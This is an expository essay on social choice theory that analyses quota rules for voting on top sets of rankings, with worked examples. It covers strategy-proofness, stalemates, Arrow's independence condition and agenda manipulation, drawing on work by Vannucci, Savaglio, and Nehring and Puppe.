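Suppose the committee of five ranks three sites for its new office with a quota of 3. A and B report abc, C reports acb, D reports bac and E reports cba. A, B and C rank a first, so the block {a} has three supporters. A, B and D rank a and b above c, so {a, b} also has three. Each of the other four blocks has one supporter, so the group's ranking is abc. If D reports bca instead, {a, b} has only two supporters, and the group puts a first and ties b with c.

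When there are three options and no ties on the ballots, the group accepts {a} if enough voters rank a first, and {a, b} if enough voters rank c last. With more options, the result also depends on how many voters have the same top two, the same top three, and so on, regardless of order.

With m options there are 2ᵐ − 2 blocks and m(m − 1) questions of the form "is x at least as good as y?". The two numbers are equal for three options, but for ten options there are 1,022 blocks and only 90 questions. Counting the votes is still easy because each voter supports at most m − 1 blocks, so a hundred voters who rank ten options support at most 900 blocks in total.

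### When the accepted blocks form a ranking

Two blocks fit into one ranking only if one of them contains the other. For example, the group cannot accept both {a} and {b}, because a and b cannot both rank first. If the quotas for {a} and {b} added up to n or less, enough voters could rank a first and enough others b first for both blocks to pass. The quotas of any two incompatible blocks must therefore add up to more than n.

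This condition is also sufficient, because two incompatible blocks could then both pass only if some voter supported both. When any two accepted blocks are nested, the blocks determine the ranking. The smallest block goes on top, followed by the alternatives that the next block adds, and so on.

Weak neutrality requires equal quotas only for compatible blocks, but with three or more options this makes all the quotas equal. For example, {a, b} is compatible with both {a} and {b} because it contains them, so all three must have the same quota, even though {a} and {b} are incompatible. Similar chains connect every pair of blocks. The single quota must then be more than n/2.

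Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, requires only that the quotas be positive and weakly neutral, which is too little to guarantee a group ranking. Suppose three voters report abc, bca and cab, and the quota is 1. Each of the six blocks has a supporter, so the group accepts all six and has no ranking.

The missing condition is a case of the *intersection property* in Nehring and Puppe's *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation* (2010). This property requires that, however we choose one winning coalition for each answer in a minimal contradictory set, the coalitions have a voter in common. For quotas, it reduces to Dietrich and List's inequality for linked questions.

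For blocks, every minimal contradictory set has two members, either a yes to each of two incompatible blocks or a yes and a no to the same block. This is because if all the accepted blocks are nested, they form a ranking that supports exactly those blocks. Pairwise comparisons also have minimal contradictory sets of three, so simple majority works on blocks but not on pairs.

Nehring and Puppe ask the same questions in terms of the lower-ranked options. For each set of options, they ask whether it consists of some option and everything no better than it. They report that majority voting on these questions is consistent, and leave readers to judge whether this "solves" Arrow's problem. Vannucci describes the two lists of questions as different, but they are the same apart from one question whose answer is always yes. This is because a set consists of some option and everything no better than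 it exactly when all the remaining options are above the set.

### Three small examples

Each row of the table has three voters and a quota of 2.

| Voters' rankings | Accepted blocks | Group ranking | Majority on each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab | none | a, b and c tied | a cycle |
| abc, bca, acb | {a} | a, then b and c tied | abc |
| abcd, cabd, dabc | {a, b, c} | a, b and c tied, then d | abcd |

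Voting on blocks never reverses a pairwise majority when the quota is more than n/2. The group ranks x above y only if it accepts a block that contains x but not y, and everyone who supports that block prefers x to y. But voting on blocks can produce ties where pairwise majorities give a clear order. In the second row, two of the three voters prefer b to c, but no block that separates b from c has two supporters.

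If three voters rank three options at random without ties, voting on blocks gives a complete order in 61% of cases, one tied pair in 33% and a three-way tie in 6%. Majority voting on pairs gives a complete order in 94% of cases and a cycle in the other 6%, the same cases where voting on blocks gives a three-way tie.

Ties are much more common in large groups with divided opinions. An option can be alone at the top only if more than half of the voters rank it first. If the most popular of ten candidates is the first choice of 40% of the voters, at least two candidates must share the top place.

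### Which rules are strategy-proof

The voters now have preferences over group rankings. One ranking lies *between* two others if it agrees with them on every block where they agree with each other. For example, a three-way tie lies between abc and cba, because no block has the support of both. A voter has single-peaked preferences if they like their own ranking best and never prefer a group ranking to one that lies between it and their own. A voter with such preferences who ranks the options abc therefore cannot prefer cba to a three-way tie.

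Savaglio and Vannucci prove that a rule is strategy-proof for such voters exactly when it gives each block its own winning family and the accepted blocks always form a ranking. Their theorem covers a wider class of structures that includes rankings with ties.

1. As with separate yes-or-no questions, a lie never wins a voter their own answer on a block where honesty would not. The honest result therefore lies between the voter's ranking and the result of the lie, so the voter does not prefer the lie.
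2. Conversely, under a strategy-proof rule the honest result must always lie between the voter's ranking and the result of any lie, since otherwise some single-peaked voter would gain by lying. Suppose a voter changes from one report that supports a block to another that also supports it. If the group accepts the block after either report, it must accept it after both, because each report could be the honest one. The same is true of two reports that both oppose the block. The decision therefore depends only on who supports the block, and a similar comparison shows that an extra supporter never hurts it.

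The theorem depends on voters having single-peaked preferences over rankings. Suppose a group ranks five applicants for two jobs and settles ties by lot. Voter 1 ranks them abcde, voter 2 eabcd and voter 3 bcdea. With a quota of 2, no block passes, so all five applicants are tied and a has a 40% chance of a job. If voter 1 instead reports eabcd, the group adopts that ranking, and e and a get the jobs. Lying therefore helps voter 1 if this voter cares above all about hiring a. Such a voter prefers eabcd to the five-way tie, even though the tie lies between abcde and eabcd, so the voter's preferences are not single-peaked. They are still reasonable for someone who cares about who gets hired.

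### Classes of strategy-proof rules

Vannucci lists several overlapping classes of these rules. The examples in the table are for three voters and three options.

| Class | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive quorum systems | For each block, any two winning coalitions share a member, and every voter belongs to some minimal winning coalition | Voters 1 and 2 must both support a block of one option, and voters 1 and 3 a block of two |
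| Quota rules | Each block has a quota | Quota 1 for {a} and {a, b}, and 3 for the rest |
| Positive quota rules | No quota is 0 | The same |
| Weakly neutral rules | Compatible blocks have the same winning family | Quota 3 for every block |
| Outcome-biased rules | At least one block can never pass | Quota 4 for {c}, and 2 for the rest |
| Co-majority | Simple majority for every block | Quota 2 for every block |
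| Global stalemate | No block can ever pass | Quota 4 for every block |

The definition of inclusive quorum systems also needs an extra condition, that winning coalitions for incompatible blocks overlap. Suppose voter 1 alone decides on {a}, voter 2 alone on {b} and voter 3 alone on {c}. Any two winning coalitions for the same block share a member, but if voter 1 ranks a first and voter 2 ranks b first, the incompatible blocks {a} and {b} both pass.

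Two winning coalitions for the same block need not overlap, because passing the same block twice creates no contradiction. Quota rules can therefore protect an existing ranking, as the quotas of 1 and 3 in the table do. If the current ranking is abc, one voter who ranks a first is enough to keep a on top, and b can replace a only if all three voters rank b first. In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, Nehring and Puppe prove that a "minority veto rule" of this kind exists for every possible status quo exactly when the space of results is a *median space*. In such a space, for any three results, some result lies between each two of them.

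### Co-majority as a compromise

For three voters, the co-majority ranking is the median in this sense, because it lies between every two of their rankings. For any number of voters, it also minimises the total distance to their rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of blocks that exactly one of them supports. For example, abc and acb are two apart because they differ on {a, b} and {a, c}. The total is minimal because simple majority leaves as few voters as possible in disagreement on each block, and the accepted blocks always form a ranking.

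Vannucci calls the "Condorcet-Kemeny median rule" a quota rule. However, the rule usually named after the mathematician John Kemeny measures distance pair by pair, and it can choose a different ranking. It does so for the voters who report abc, bca and acb, if we count half a disagreement when only one of two rankings ties a pair.

| Group ranking | Total distance by blocks | Total distance by pairs |
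|---|---|---|
| a, then b and c tied | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 0.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.5 |
| abc | 0 + 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |

Co-majority chooses the tie, and Kemeny's rule chooses abc. Vannucci warns that finding a median ranking can be computationally hard, but the hardness results he cites concern pairwise distances, whereas finding the co-majority ranking only requires counting the blocks on the ballots.

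Savaglio and Vannucci prove that, for an odd number of voters, co-majority is the only anonymous and *bi-idempotent* rule in their class. A rule is bi-idempotent if, whenever every voter reports one of two given rankings, the group adopts one of those two.

1. Suppose k voters put a first and tie the rest, while the others put b first and tie the rest. The group must accept exactly one of {a} and {b} for every k, so their quotas must add up to n + 1.
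2. Suppose instead that k voters report abc and the others tie everything. The group must accept both {a} and {a, b} or neither, so these blocks must have equal quotas.
3. The same holds for every other pair of nested blocks, so with three or more options all quotas equal (n + 1)/2.

### Unanimous preferences and stalemates

Every rule in the class satisfies basic Pareto if its quotas are positive. If every voter finds x at least as good as y, nobody supports a block that contains y but not x, so the group never accepts such a block and never ranks y above x. Basic Pareto is a weak condition, since even the global stalemate satisfies it.

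Weak Pareto neither implies basic Pareto nor follows from it. A rule that always produces a complete order can satisfy weak Pareto, but it fails basic Pareto when all voters find two options equally good, because basic Pareto then requires the group to tie them. Co-majority satisfies basic Pareto but fails weak Pareto in the four-option example. The voters report abcd, cabd and dabc, so all three prefer a to b, but the group ties a with b. Vannucci calls such a result a *stalemate*.

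Suppose all n voters prefer x to y. Each voter then supports at least one block that contains x but not y, and exactly one if x is directly above y in their ranking. With m options there are 2ᵐ⁻² such blocks. If every block needs q supporters to pass, a stalemate in which none of these blocks passes is possible exactly when n is at most 2ᵐ⁻²(q − 1).

- *Three options.* There are two such blocks, so weak Pareto requires 2(q − 1) to be less than n. Since q must also exceed n/2, the only solution is simple majority with an odd number of voters.
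- *Four or more options.* There are at least four such blocks. Because q is more than n/2, 4(q − 1) is at least 2(n − 1), which is at least n for two or more voters. No quota works.

Different quotas for different blocks do not help. With four options x, y, z and w, the quotas for {x, z} and {x, w} must add up to at least n + 1, because these blocks are incompatible. Up to n − 1 voters can therefore support one or the other without either passing. To prevent a stalemate between x and y, {x} must pass with a single supporter, and so must {y}. But {x} and {y} are also incompatible, so they cannot both have a quota of 1.

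No anonymous rule for four or more options is therefore both weakly Paretian and strategy-proof for all single-peaked voters. Vannucci's claim that all the anonymous rules in question admit stalemates is slightly too strong, because co-majority never produces one with three options and an odd number of voters.

### Is a stalemate a defect or a signal?

Vannucci argues that a stalemate can be useful as an "error message", warning that the voters are in severe conflict and that the group should address it before deciding. Possible responses include giving people better information, redistributing resources or using a further procedure to pick an efficient option. On this view, a rule that always gave a definite ranking would hide the conflict.

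The four-option example is hard to reconcile with this argument. All three voters rank a above b. They disagree only about where c and d belong, and even there pairwise majorities give a consistent ranking, abcd. The stalemate arises because the voters differ on which options belong above a, which splits their support among {a}, {a, c} and {a, d}. The signal is also unreliable in the other direction. When three voters report abc, bca and cab, the cycle produces a three-way tie but not a stalemate, because there is no pair on which all the voters agree.

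A group that needs only one winner could drop any option in the top tier that every voter likes less than another option there. In the example, it would drop b and choose between a and c. This restores efficiency while adding little complexity, but the combined procedure is no longer guaranteed to be strategy-proof.

Vannucci also defends the rules as efficient in a different sense. He holds that if voters judge group rankings only by their distance, in blocks, from their own ranking, there is never another ranking that everyone prefers to the rule's result. This is true of co-majority, because it minimises the total distance, but not of every quota rule. Suppose three voters report bacd, acbd and abdc, and each block needs unanimous support. No block has it, so the group ties all four options, at a distance of three from each voter's ranking. All three voters would prefer abcd, which is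 only two away from each of their rankings.

### Arrow's independence condition

Kenneth Arrow's condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how voters rank those two. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) restates this as requiring a rule to split into a separate function for each pair of options, and gives pairwise majority voting as an example.

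Voting on blocks can change how the group ranks two alternatives even when no voter changes how they rank those two. When three voters report abc, bca and acb, co-majority ties b with c. If the first voter moves a from first place to last and reports bca, two voters support {b}, and the group ranks b above c.

The change goes only from a tie to a strict preference, and a quota above n/2 prevents it from reversing the order. The group ranks b above c only if more than half of the voters prefer b, so it cannot rank c above b while the voters' opinions about b and c stay the same. Voting on blocks therefore satisfies a weaker condition that, as Vannucci reports, Huang proposed in 2014. Under this condition, if the group ranks x above y in one profile, it must rank x at least level with y in every profile where each voter's opinion about x and y is unchanged.

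Arrow's full condition leaves very little room when there are three or more options and voters may report any ranking. Arrow proved that only dictatorships satisfy both independence and weak Pareto. In 1972, Robert Wilson dropped weak Pareto and assumed only that, for any two options x and y, some profile leads the group to find x at least as good as y. He proved that three kinds of rule remain:

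- a dictatorship,
- an inverse dictatorship, in which the group reverses one voter's preferences,
- the global stalemate.

Bengt Hansson had already proved in 1969 that anonymity, neutrality between options and independence together allow only the global stalemate. This also follows from Wilson's theorem. Neutrality guarantees Wilson's assumption, because swapping x and y on every ballot swaps them in the result, and anonymity excludes both kinds of dictator. Without neutrality, other rules are possible. For instance, always ranking the options alphabetically satisfies anonymity and independence.

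Vannucci keeps Wilson's assumption but replaces anonymity and neutrality with a weaker condition, that influence must be shared to a minimal extent. If one voter can ensure, for some pair of options, that the group finds the first at least as good as the second, then some coalition without that voter must be able to do the same for some pair. The global stalemate is again the only rule that satisfies these conditions. No rule satisfies them if the group must also adopt any ranking that all voters share.

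Savaglio and Vannucci keep a form of independence that applies to blocks instead of pairs. A group that adopts co-majority gives up Arrow's condition and, when there are four or more options, weak Pareto, but it gets an anonymous rule that treats options alike and always produces a ranking. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much ties matter to the group. They matter little to a committee sorting grant applications into rough tiers, but a committee that must pick a single winner may be left with most of its options tied.

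Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, instead ask whether each option on each shortlist is an acceptable choice from that shortlist. They find that the possible rules depend on how consistent the group's choices must be. If an option that is acceptable on each of two shortlists must also be acceptable when the group merges them, this requirement alone makes the rule almost dictatorial. If the group drops requirements of this kind, they find that certain quota rules become possible.

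### Control of the agenda

Arrow's main argument for independence was that it prevents people from manipulating the result by adding or removing options. Co-majority is vulnerable to this if the group sets the agenda first and then ranks only the options on it. In the four-option example, the group ties a, b and c and puts d last. If someone removes d before the vote, the ballots become abc, cab and abc, and the group ranks a above b above c. A supporter of a therefore gains by keeping d off the agenda, even though d would have come last.

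Vannucci's remedy is to collect preferences on all admissible options at the same time as proposals for the agenda. The group ranks every option and then deletes those not on the agenda. Deleting them cannot change the order of the rest. In the example, a, b and c stay tied whether or not d is on the agenda. The method works for any rule that produces a ranking, whether or not the rule satisfies independence. However, voters must rank options that the group will never consider, which is a burden if there are dozens of them.

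The method also protects only the selection of the agenda from among the admissible options. If d had never been admissible, the group would have ranked a first. Vannucci assumes that a separate procedure determines which options are admissible, so whoever controls that procedure can still influence the result. But the order in which the group considers the options gives nobody power, because a complete ranking without cycles leads to the same choice whatever the order.
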